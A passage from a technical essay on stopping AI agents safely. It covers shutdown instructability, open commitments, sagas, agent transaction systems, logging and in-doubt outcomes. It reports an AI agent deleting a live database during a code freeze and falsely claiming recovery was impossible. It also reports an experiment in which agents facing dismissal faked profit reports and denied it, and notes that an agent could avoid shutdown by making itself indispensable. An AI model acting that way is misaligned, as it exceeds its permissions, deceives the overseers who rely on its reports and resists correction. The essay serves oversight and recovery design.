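Gunter and colleagues prove a limited result about whether safety in testing carries over to a slightly different setting. Suppose every policy within some margin of the best possible one reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average in the tested setting. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, policies within half that margin of the best take fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided they do not play dead. The proof requires a known reward function and near-optimal behaviour, which the roaster probably cannot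 establish for its agent.

### Shutdown instructability and abortable plans

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make harmless shutdown part of the definition of a controllable agent. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever a person asks it to.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would have a lower expected value than shutting it down.
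- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero for the person, where zero is a neutral level.

Caution closes a loophole in the other two conditions. An agent could obey every order and still avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable, because a sensible person would not order a shutdown that was sure to cause serious harm. In Carey and Everitt's model, shutdown also covers any sub-agents. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the person, but acknowledge that the approach requires constant supervision, which may be impractical.

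Caution resembles the reachability condition but can lead to a different result. Suppose the price of coffee is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount overnight. The expected loss on 100 unprotected tonnes is then zero. If the roaster's utility is simply money, an agent that leaves the coffee unprotected can pass the test for caution even though the company could lose $20,000. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk, so someone has to include that aversion in the function. Because the test applies to total utility, profits from the agent's earlier work can also offset harm from its shutdown.

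An agent can meet the reachability condition by keeping a safe state within reach and still ignore every halt order. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, address obedience by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez notes that their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can manage the transition to a safe state. The reachability condition therefore complements the priority rule by making a halt order safe to give.

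Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called a plan "abortable" in his notes on low-impact AI if it is designed so that an abort procedure can begin at any point and leave little further impact. Buying coffee in four protected lots follows the same principle, because the plan includes a way to stop partway through.

Yudkowsky's standard differs from the reachability condition mainly in limiting impact rather than harm. A hurried sale of futures may change more in the world than doing nothing and still be safer. Judging an abort by its impact also requires a baseline, which raises the problem of the car on the bend again. But limiting impact may prevent harms nobody thought to list, whereas the roaster's $5,000 limit protects only against a loss that someone anticipated.

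### When no safe state is within reach

Some useful tasks include periods when the nearest safe state is far away. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing". Landing was the safe state, and it could be hours away. If T were 15 minutes, hardly any flight could take off. Whoever sets T must therefore allow the time the task needs or decide that the task is not worth the risk.

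Sometimes no safe state is available. *The Law of Stop* imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity returns only over several days. In a smaller emergency, the coffee exchange might suspend trading just after the roaster's purchase, leaving no way to sell the futures. In such cases an instruction to "go to a safe state" is useless, so someone needs to name the least bad state still available.

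Choosing that state requires a judgement about which harms matter most. Suppose the roaster can resell the coffee to a dealer at a guaranteed loss of $6,000, or hold it overnight with an expected loss of zero but a small chance of losing $20,000 or more. Holding the coffee minimises the expected loss, while reselling it limits the worst outcome. The reachability condition does not determine which to choose, because both options exceed the company's $5,000 limit on possible losses. If people could be hurt, ranking the options by money alone would be inadequate.

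A least bad state also needs someone's immediate attention, whereas a safe state could be left until morning. If the roaster holds the coffee, the agent or its harness should alert the head of purchasing at once. The people affected also need to know that help is coming. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages and onto the track.

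## Open commitments: orders, positions and promises

A commitment is anything an agent has begun or promised that others rely on or that can still change in value. A safe state gives people time to deal with open commitments, but someone still has to decide how each one ends. The roaster can cancel an order that no supplier has accepted, but it cannot recall a confidential price list that its agent has emailed to the wrong supplier.

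### Five ways to end a commitment

Commitments fall into five classes, according to what someone can still do about them.

| Class | What someone can still do | Determinate end state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Cancel it before anyone accepts or relies on it | The other party has confirmed the cancellation, and nothing went through in the meantime | An order for paper cups that the supplier has not accepted |
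| Offset | Take a later action that balances some or all of the effect | The later action has gone through, and what remains is within a stated limit | 100 tonnes of unprotected coffee |
| Complete | Finish the remaining steps, if stopping partway would be worse | The last step has gone through, and no further work follows from it | Payment for beans that have already arrived |
| Hand over | Pass it to someone who can look after it | A named person has accepted it and has the necessary information and access | A price held for a café until Friday |
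| Disclose | Tell the people it affects | Those people know, and someone has recorded what happened | A price list sent to the wrong supplier |

A commitment can change class while no one is monitoring it. The roaster can withdraw the order for cups until the supplier accepts it, but after that may have to pay a fee or take the cups. If an action's outcome is unknown, as with the packaging order in (A), someone has to find out what happened before choosing a class.

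A similar scale can help screen an agent's actions before they run. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rates each tool call by how well a later call could reverse it. The five tiers are an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under a stated condition, compensation at a loss, irreversible use of something, and an effect outside the system. The last two score zero. A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks any sequence that scores below 0.8.

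This caution can reduce task performance. Kang and colleagues tested six models in three areas of simulated customer service, and average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and area. On retail tasks, one model's average fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Reward does not measure prevented harm, so the blocking may have had benefits that do not appear in these figures. The scale also measures only reversibility, which is a poor guide to how hard a commitment is to settle. For example, the email to the café would score zero as an outside effect, but the roaster can settle that promise by keeping it.

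### Knight Capital and the positions left behind

On a financial market, an order is an instruction to buy or sell that nobody has yet carried out. Once a trade takes place, the buyer or seller has a position, which is a holding or obligation whose value keeps changing. Cancelling orders prevents new positions but leaves existing ones in place.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on unwanted positions after a software failure on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

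Knight had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that activated it. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count of what had been filled, without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders for requests it had already filled.

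The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, so staff looked for the fault while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

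When the orders stopped, Knight had a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other stocks, and would have to buy them back. The SEC's figure for the loss does not separate what Knight had lost by then from what it lost afterwards. A faster stop would have left much smaller positions, but Knight would still have had to close them. If the positions had built up at a steady rate, a stop after five minutes would have left about $740 million of them.

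Knight's staff also had trouble working out what the firm held. The unwanted trades collected in an account that contained positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from. The account's $2 million limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. The main monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

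### What market rules require of a kill function

In the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to, under Article 12 of the technical standard RTS 6. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm does not need a single button or piece of software, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately. Trading venues need a similar function. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a venue to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. The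 venue must also be able to cancel completed trades, but only when its own systems malfunction, so a fault inside a member firm, like Knight's, would not qualify.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and mainly concerns what happens before an order reaches the market. SEC staff summarise its financial controls as preventing orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or look erroneous or duplicated. The adopting notice, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), adds that surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately. In the Knight case, the SEC also applied the rule's general duty to manage risk to the firm's response on the day, and found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, likewise focuses on keeping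 erroneous orders out in its advice on testing these controls (*Market Access Rule*).

None of these provisions covers what a firm should do with its remaining positions. Leaving this open is defensible, because closing large positions quickly can disturb the market again. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while prices moved by more than 10%. But a firm with only a kill function still has to decide, under pressure, who will close its positions and how fast.

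Cancelling every order can increase a firm's exposure. Suppose the halt had reached the roaster's agent a minute later, after it had placed an order to sell the futures but before anyone had bought them. A function that cancelled everything would have removed that protective order along with the unwanted ones. Article 12 requires firms to be able to cancel some orders and leave others, but the firm has to know beforehand which ones are protective.

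### Holding, hedging or selling the coffee

The roaster has no order left to cancel for the 100 tonnes of coffee in (B). It can hold the coffee unprotected, hedge it by selling futures, or sell it to a dealer. Suppose hedging costs $500 in fees and selling to a dealer still means a $6,000 loss. The table shows the roaster's gain or loss from the moment it chooses, for price changes of 20 cents per kilogram ($200 per tonne).

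| Choice | Price falls 20 cents/kg | Price unchanged | Price rises 20 cents/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −$20,000 | $0 | +$20,000 |
| Hedge | −$500 | −$500 | −$500 |
| Sell | −$6,000 | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |

On these figures, hedging is usually the best choice. It limits the loss for a small fee, keeps the beans available for roasting and leaves the head of purchasing free to sell them later. Selling makes more sense if the halt order came because the agent had bought coffee the company didn't want. Holding is a bet on the price that might be sensible, but a person should decide whether to make it.

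The table's figures hold only if futures move exactly in line with the price of this coffee. If they moved only 90% as far, a 20-cent fall would cost the roaster $2,500. The hedge also creates a second position to manage. If the price rises by 20 cents, the futures lose $20,000, and the broker will want cash to cover this well before the roaster earns anything from the more valuable coffee. Selling futures also cannot recover earlier losses, such as the $4,000 in the timeline above.

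A smaller trade may be enough at first. The roaster had decided that 25 unprotected tonnes were acceptable overnight, so selling futures for 75 tonnes would reach a safe state. The head of purchasing could decide about the rest in the morning. Whether the agent should make this trade itself depends on what authority it has after a halt order.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Selling futures to offset a purchase is an example of compensation, a later action that counteracts an earlier one that can't be erased. Database engineers have a standard way to organise compensations across a workflow.

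A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The database typically locks the records involved while the transaction runs, which becomes impractical when the work takes hours or involves other companies. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga, which divides a long transaction into shorter ones. Each short transaction has a compensating operation that can undo its effects (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026).

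Suppose the roaster's coffee purchase is a saga with five steps:

1. Reserve warehouse space. *Compensation: release the space.*
2. Pay the seller a refundable deposit. *Compensation: claim the deposit back.*
3. Buy the coffee.
4. Sell the futures.
5. Book a delivery date.

If step 3 fails, the software claims the deposit back and then releases the warehouse space. It runs the compensations in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Here, the roaster should keep the space until it is sure that no coffee is coming.

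Once step 3 succeeds, the seller will not take the coffee back. Engineers often call such a step the pivot, because the workflow must go forward from there. The steps before it need compensations, and the steps after it should be safe to retry until they succeed. Which step counts as the pivot is partly a business decision, because the roaster could treat a sale to the dealer as the compensation for step 3 if it accepted a $6,000 loss.

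A compensation can also fail. If the seller refuses to refund the deposit, the saga is neither finished nor undone. The software can try again or use another method, but if those fail, a person has to take over. Even a successful compensation may not restore the original situation, since other people may have seen the intermediate steps and acted on them.

Sagas were designed for failures. When a step fails, the workflow can't continue as planned, and going back is the obvious response. But a halt order may arrive when every step has succeeded, and the word "halt" doesn't specify whether to go back or forward. If it arrives after step 2, the roaster can reasonably go back. If it arrives after step 3, the roaster needs step 4 to limit its risk, but step 5 can wait, so going forward to a safe state doesn't require finishing the whole saga.

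### Atomix

Several research groups adapted these ideas for AI agents in 2026. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tackle a gap in sagas, which is that nobody can compensate for some actions. Their software sits between an agent and its tools and treats each action according to its type:

- Reversible actions, such as hotel reservations, run immediately, and Atomix reverses them if the transaction fails. The reversal may cost money.
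- Changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, take effect only when the transaction commits, meaning that it becomes final.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails, also wait until the transaction commits. In the meantime, the agent receives a message that the email is queued.

Before a transaction can commit, the program coordinating the agents declares the transaction's list of actions complete. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive and conflict with the transaction. If the transaction aborts, Atomix discards the unsent emails and reverses the reservations, starting with those that depend on others.

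Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether transactions that should have failed would still send emails. They ran 500 trials for each method, and Atomix sent none of the emails. A saga that relied on compensation sent 400, because it could not unsend them. Two other methods also sent none, but only after the researchers wrote extra code for the email tool. Atomix sent all 500 emails in a matching set of trials where it should have sent them.

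In another test, the researchers injected faults into 30% of an agent's tool calls during simulated retail tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly. With six of the alternatives, it completed between 0% and 7%. With a method that replays work from saved checkpoints, it completed 16 tasks, which is not meaningfully different from the result with Atomix.

The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, 300 of 500 went out. Atomix also covers only tools that the agent reaches through it. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, one may succeed and the other fail. Atomix reports such partial results to an operator, who can then see what still needs attention after a halt.

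The email trials covered five reasons for aborting a transaction, including tool failures and timeouts, but not a person's halt order. An abort would probably work the same way after a halt order, but it would change nothing for the roaster's café, because the agent has already sent its email.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but checks an agent's task as a whole before its effects become final. The agent edits a temporary copy of its files, while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Cordon tracks which results influenced which actions, then checks them together. This can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel.

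The main test used 45 workflows built to include such risks. Without protection, the agent carried out a forbidden action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped the action in time in 14 workflows, and Cordon did so in all 45. Cordon's developers also wrote the workflows, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they had not considered.

A smaller test more closely resembles a halt. The researchers ran five scripted failures three times each, undid the agent's changes and checked whether work could resume. Cordon passed all 15 checks, and its undo step took a median of about 4 milliseconds. Two simple ways of restoring files with Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, passed none because they left untracked files behind. A more thorough Git method passed 12.

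Cordon's rules for recovering from a crash show what could happen after an abrupt stop. If a command had run partway, Cordon requires a manual review. If the transaction had passed its checks and was about to become final, Cordon may finish applying the file changes when it restarts. Messages waiting in the outbox stay there. These rules are sensible after a crash, but after a halt order the roaster would need to cancel the waiting messages and decide whether it still wanted the file changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that once an action has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it and support actions to compensate for it.

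### Robust Agent Compensation

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) lets tools act immediately and logs each call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, undoes all the completed calls in reverse order. Developers can specify which tool undoes which, for example by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight". Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find a match.

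Perera and colleagues compared agents with and without RAC on simulated customer service tasks. With RAC, the success rate, which included cases where the agent correctly declined to act, rose from 82% to 97% for airlines, from 90% to 100% for retail and from 45% to 99% for telecoms. A competing system based on sagas did about as well. Its published code did not run, so the researchers had to repair and partly rebuild it, and the comparison may not be entirely fair to that system.

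One of the harder tests of RAC resembles the clean-up after a halt. An agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with a small, fast model, but in none of three with a more capable one. These are very few runs, but they suggest that undoing several successful actions remains difficult, even for software designed to do it.

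If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this simplification because raising an error every time would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text on a screen. But the rule also covers the most serious cases, such as the roaster's email to the café, which no tool can unsend. RAC could report that it had undone the agent's work while the promise in that email still stood. The published procedure also stops at the first compensation that fails, leaving any earlier actions in place.

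Connecting RAC to a halt order would need care. If the harness interrupts a tool call and reports it as a failure, RAC may first retry the call. If RAC then undoes everything, it could cancel arrangements that the roaster wants to keep.

Atomix and RAC also give each tool a fixed way to undo its actions, which suits hotel bookings better than market positions. If the listed way to undo a coffee purchase is to sell the coffee, either system would take the $6,000 loss even when a $500 hedge was available.

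### The promise to the café

An agent is not a legal person, so the promise to hold a price for the café in (C) can bind only the company. A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in 2024, after a chatbot misinformed an Air Canada customer about refunds. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay compensation. That case concerned misleading information rather than an offer, but companies would be unwise to expect more lenient treatment for their agents' promises.

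Whether the roaster may withdraw the offer depends on the applicable law. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, a merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer open must generally do so for the stated time, up to three months. The parties might dispute whether an agent's email counts as signed. In English law, the roaster can usually withdraw the offer if the café learns of the withdrawal before accepting, unless the café has given something in return for keeping the offer open.

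The café may also have relied on the promise, for example by printing a new menu. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, describe a similar problem with an agent that proposes meeting times and then sends invitations. If the proposed times are wrong, the software can easily repeat the first step, but people already have invitations for the old times. Their system does not undo a step on its own if later work has used its output. It repeats the whole task instead, which doesn't help someone who has just ordered the agent to halt.

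Keeping the promise is probably cheaper than arguing about it. If the café wants 200 kilograms and the price of coffee has risen by 10 cents per kilogram, honouring the old price costs the roaster $20. If the offer was much larger, or the agent had no permission to make it, the head of purchasing might want to withdraw it and should get legal advice before writing to the café.

If the roaster keeps the promise, the café needs the name of a person who will take its order, but not a detailed account of what happened to the agent. That person needs to know the price, quantity and deadline. The sales staff need to know them too, so that nobody quotes the café a different price. Someone must also read the agent's mailbox until Friday. Otherwise, the café could accept the offer on Thursday and hear nothing back, even though everyone at the roaster who knew about the promise intended to keep it.

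## Records: knowing afterwards what was done

The head of purchasing can settle a commitment only after learning that it exists. After a halt order, this knowledge has to come from records, because the agent may no longer be running. For each action, the agent's successor (whoever takes over, whether a colleague, an engineer or another program) needs to find out what the agent intended, whether it sent the request, whether the other party confirmed the request, what is still unknown, and who authorised the action.

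For the packaging order in (A), a useful log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:58:10 | Intention: order packaging for $40,000. Reference PKG-118. Authority: head of purchasing's instruction of Monday, limit $50,000. |
| 14:58:11 | Request sent to the supplier. |
| 15:00:00 | Halt order from the head of purchasing. |
| 15:00:05 | Loop ended. Outcome of PKG-118 unknown. |

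The note about authority shows that the order was within the agent's limit, which helps the head of purchasing decide what to do next. A similar note about the café's price would show whether the agent was allowed to promise it.

### Logging the intention before the effect

In write-ahead logging, a program records what it is about to do before it does it. Databases have long used this method to recover from crashes. When a database restarts, it uses the log to complete the transactions it had committed and reverse the ones it had not. A harness can follow the same order for each tool call:

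1. Write the intended call and its inputs to the log.
2. Wait until the write has succeeded.
3. Run the tool.
4. Write the result to the log before showing it to anyone.

If the harness wrote to the log only after running the tool, a stop between those two steps could leave a $40,000 order that appears in no record, and a successor would have no reason to look for it.

Joshi's paper on harnesses makes this rule part of "card S1", one of 30 cards that each describe a design decision. The card requires a harness to log every call with side effects before the tool starts. After a crash, each call must have exactly one result. If the real result is missing, the harness inserts the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or it refuses to continue until a person has resolved the matter. Joshi tested this by killing the harness before, during and after a tool call and then restarting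 it. The rule held, though the tests used Joshi's own harness, with scripted replies in place of a real model. One error remained unsolved: after a crash, the harness also marked a call that had never started as "outcome unknown" instead of "not run". That error is on the safe side, but it gives the successor more to check.

### Where the halt can fall in the packaging order

The log narrows down what may have happened to the packaging order, but it does not always settle it.

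| When the halt falls | What the log contains | What has happened | May a successor send the order again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harness logs the intention | Nothing | The order never left | Yes, if the roaster still wants it |
| After logging, before sending | Intention, no result | The order never left | Only with a safeguard against duplicates |
| While the order is in transit or in the supplier's queue | Intention, no result | The supplier may still accept it | Only with a safeguard against duplicates |
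| After the supplier accepts, before the harness logs the reply | Intention, no result | The order exists | Only with a safeguard against duplicates |
| After the harness logs the reply | Intention and confirmation | The order exists | No |

In three of these five cases the log records an intention but no result, and a successor cannot tell them apart. The order is then in doubt, meaning the agent may have sent it but nobody at the roaster knows the outcome. A separate "request sent" entry does not always settle this, because the harness has to write it just before or just after the request leaves, and the halt can fall between the entry and the request.

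### An idempotency key for the packaging order

An idempotency key is a label that makes a repeated request harmless. In this example, the key is PKG-118. The harness logs it with the intention and sends it with the order, and the supplier's system stores it with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored outcome instead of placing a second order.

A successor who finds PKG-118 without a result can therefore send the identical request again. If the first request was lost, the supplier now receives the order, and if it arrived, the reply confirms the existing order. Either way, the roaster ends up with one order and knows about it.

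*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by AI agents, shows that an agent cannot guarantee exactly one order just by checking whether the order exists before resending it, if effects may appear late. In the timeline above, the supplier's system accepted the packaging order from its queue at 15:40. Anyone who checked at 15:30 would have found nothing, and resending without a key would have produced a second $40,000 order. But the check would also have found nothing if the first request had been lost, and then not resending would have left the roaster without packaging. Resending with the same key until the supplier acknowledges the request works in both cases. The study counts a duplicate even if someone later reverses it, since a customer refunded for a double charge has still been charged twice.

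After a halt order, however, the roaster may not want the packaging. Resending the order with the key removes the doubt by ensuring that the order exists, which is wrong if the head of purchasing would rather cancel it. It would then be better to ask the supplier to cancel any order with the key PKG-118, including one that arrives later. If the supplier's system can cancel only orders it has already accepted, the successor may have to resend the order and then cancel it, perhaps for a fee.

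Preventing duplicates also differs from finding out what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately interrupted tool calls to test both. In 200 pairs of a crash and a replay, software with all its safeguards produced no repeated effects, while each of the simpler versions produced 117. When Xu switched off reconciliation, the step that compares the log with the other system's records, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained ambiguous in all 100 cases where the crash came after the effect. Because the cases were constructed, these rates do not predict how often a real company would have the problem, but the results support keeping the supplier's receipts alongside the agent's log. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposal for software that runs agents, takes this approach and matches logged intentions against receipts, because earlier systems show that a local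 log alone is insufficient for outside effects.

### The half-updated stock database

The roaster owns the stock database in (D), so a successor can read it directly. Suppose the harness logs the old and new value of each record before changing it, and logs the result afterwards. If the halt comes between records 400 and 401, the log has 400 intentions with results, and the other 600 records are untouched. If the halt comes during the change to record 401, the log also has one intention without a result, and the successor has to check that record. The new value means the change went through, and the old value means it did not. Any other value means someone has changed the record since, and a person should find out why.

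How the log expresses a change determines whether the successor can safely repeat it. Suppose the change lowers the stock of a house blend from 150 to 120 kilograms. Running "set to 120" twice has the same result as running it once, but running "subtract 30" twice removes 60 kilograms. Even "set to 120" would overwrite a sale if warehouse staff had since recorded one that brought the figure to 90. The safest version is "set to 120 if the figure is still 150".

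With both values in the log, the successor can finish the remaining 600 records or restore the first 400. Finishing is usually better, because the stock figures should match what is in the warehouse. Restoring makes sense if someone halted the agent because the new figures were wrong. Either way, the successor has to do the work before the nightly job reads the database at 02:00. The agent could have avoided the problem by making all 1,000 changes in a single database transaction.

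Restarting the agent and letting it repeat the task is riskier. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on transactions for groups of agents, points out that replaying a failed task is safe only if the program does the same thing each time and repeated steps are harmless. Language-model agents meet neither condition. A new run might order a different quantity or update the records differently.

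*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) measured what agents do with half-finished work. The agents wrote blocks of code that made several changes at once. When a block failed partway, the agent rewrote it and continued. Of 143 such failures with a clear outcome, 30 were followed by a recovery that did lasting harm (an estimated 24.6% after weighting). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The others deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. These failures came from errors in the agents' own code, but a halt can also leave a database partly changed.

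The study also considered generating idempotency keys automatically from the content of each call, so that two identical calls would share a key. This would have caught every harmful change in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, and in none of the cases with a new mistake. In 30 episodes it would also have matched changes that the task required. The roaster might have the same problem if it wanted two identical deliveries of packaging. A key should therefore identify the intended action, and *Tracking State Footprints* proposes deriving it from the identifier of the task's transaction.

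### The Two Generals argument

Better software cannot remove all doubt about outcomes. The classic proof of this concerns two generals whose armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy town. An army that attacks alone will lose, so they must attack together or not at all. The first general decides whether and when to attack. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

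The generals want rules for exchanging messages that sometimes lead to an attack and always lead both of them to do the same thing, whichever messengers the enemy captures. No such rules exist:

1. Suppose there were such rules, and consider a day on which five messengers get through and both generals attack.
2. Now suppose the enemy captures the fifth messenger and any sent later. The general who sent the fifth has received exactly the same messages as before, and so still attacks. Since the rules guarantee that both generals do the same thing, the other one must attack too, without the fifth message.
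3. The same reasoning applies to the fourth messenger, then to the third, the second and the first. Both generals must therefore attack even if no messenger gets through.
4. But then the second general attacks after hearing nothing. On a day when the first general has decided against attacking and the enemy captures every messenger, the second general also hears nothing, and attacks alone. This contradicts the guarantee.

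Adding confirmations doesn't help, because the sender of the last one never knows whether it arrived. For the roaster, the last one is the supplier's reply, which may never reach the harness even though the supplier's system has accepted the order.

The roaster's problem is easier than the generals' in one respect, because the roaster does not have to act at the same moment as the supplier. It only needs to learn what the supplier's records contain. If messages get through eventually, repeating the request with the same key will produce an answer. But nobody can guarantee that the answer will come before the wind-down's deadline, because the supplier's system may be down all night.

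### The in-doubt state in two-phase commit

Database engineers met the same limit when they tried to make several systems change together. Their standard method is two-phase commit, in which one program, the coordinator, decides whether all the systems make the change. Suppose the roaster's agent is the coordinator for a transfer of coffee that is recorded in both the roaster's stock database and a warehouse company's booking system.

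1. The coordinator asks both systems whether they can make the change.
2. Each system that can do so writes this to its own log, locks the records involved and votes yes. From then on, it may not change its mind.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator logs the decision to commit. Otherwise it decides to abort.
4. The coordinator sends the decision to both systems, which carry it out and release their locks.

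A system that has voted yes but has not received the decision is in doubt. It cannot make the change on its own, because the other system may have voted no, or abandon it, because the coordinator may already have decided to commit and told the other system. It therefore has to keep its records locked and wait. Three-phase commit, a later method, adds a step that avoids this waiting after some failures, but not when the network between the systems fails.

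Two-phase commit relies on the coordinator coming back after a crash, reading its log and sending out the decision. But a coordinator that someone has halted is supposed to stay stopped, so warehouse staff could find the coffee still locked the next morning, with no program left to release it. If an agent coordinates such a change, someone else has to be able to read its log and have the authority to deliver or make the decision. In practice, many suppliers don't offer their customers' agents a voting step at all, so the roaster has to rely on keys, receipts and phone calls.

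### Listing and assigning what is unknown

Some outcomes may therefore be unknown after a halt, but the halt can still guarantee that each of them is on a list and that someone is responsible for resolving it. Write-ahead logging makes this possible, because every logged intention without a recorded result goes on the list.

For the packaging order, the entry could include PKG-118, the supplier and the amount. It could also list the head of purchasing as responsible for calling the supplier by 10:00 on Wednesday, with a request that the finance staff treat the $40,000 as spent until then. This meets the definition of a determinate state, even though nobody yet knows whether the order exists.

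The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the log, and it fails if the log fails. In Xu's tests, deliberate faults in writing the evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. A harness can reduce this risk by blocking each action until it has logged the intention to take it, although a full disk could then stop the agent from working. Safeguards also take time, and Xu's full system had about one seventh of the throughput of a version that carried on when its checks failed. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that places a few orders an hour.

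### The Replit deletion and the agent's own account

Asking an agent what it has done is not enough, though it is the quickest way to find out, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

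Lemkin then needed to know whether he could recover the data. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces posts from 18 July in which Lemkin said the agent had told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database, making a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version of the app) impossible. He added that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work". Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, wrote that the company had backups, and explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

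SaaStr's account calls the false answer deception and says it nearly prevented the recovery. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have made the answer up or not known about the recovery options. Masad's explanation fits the second possibility. The Stack noted that Replit's public documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the claim without the agent.

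The agent's reasons matter less to a successor than the fact that its answers were unreliable. LatestLY also quotes the agent saying, correctly, that it had deleted the database without permission. That statement sounded as definite as its wrong answer about the recovery. If the roaster's agent reported that an order was impossible to cancel, the head of purchasing should still call the supplier.

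An agent's account can also be wrong because of gaps in its memory. Among the faults on card S1, Joshi lists a harness that rebuilds its list of changed files as empty after summarising a long conversation and restarting. An agent relying on that list could report that it had changed nothing. Agents can falsify their accounts deliberately too. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez describes an experiment in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and then denied it. The scenario was artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but a company usually halts an agent when it already has some reason to doubt the agent.

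### Records outside the agent's reach

The remedy is an append-only log, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete existing ones. The harness, not the model, should write the entries and store them under an account that the agent's credentials cannot open. The roaster's agent can change the stock database, so the log should be kept elsewhere. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later changed or removed an entry, the codes would no longer match, and an auditor could see where.

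*The Law of Stop* recommends keeping essential records beyond an agent's access because records the agent can modify are at risk even if someone later stops it. Perez also advises institutions to keep offline copies and test that they can restore them. The data was already gone when Lemkin found out that the rollback worked.

Restoring data can remove evidence. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also discarded later parts of the AI conversation. This makes sense for a developer who wants to start again from an earlier point, but after a halt that conversation may be the best account of what went wrong, so a successor should copy it before restoring anything.

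An independent log can still contain mistakes, like the false report of an aborted command in Joshi's interruption test, so for important actions the successor should compare the log with what the supplier, the broker and the database show.

### Cutting the power

A power cut can destroy log entries that a program has already written, because the operating system usually keeps new data in memory for a while before putting it on the disk. If someone kills only the program, the operating system is still running and completes the write.

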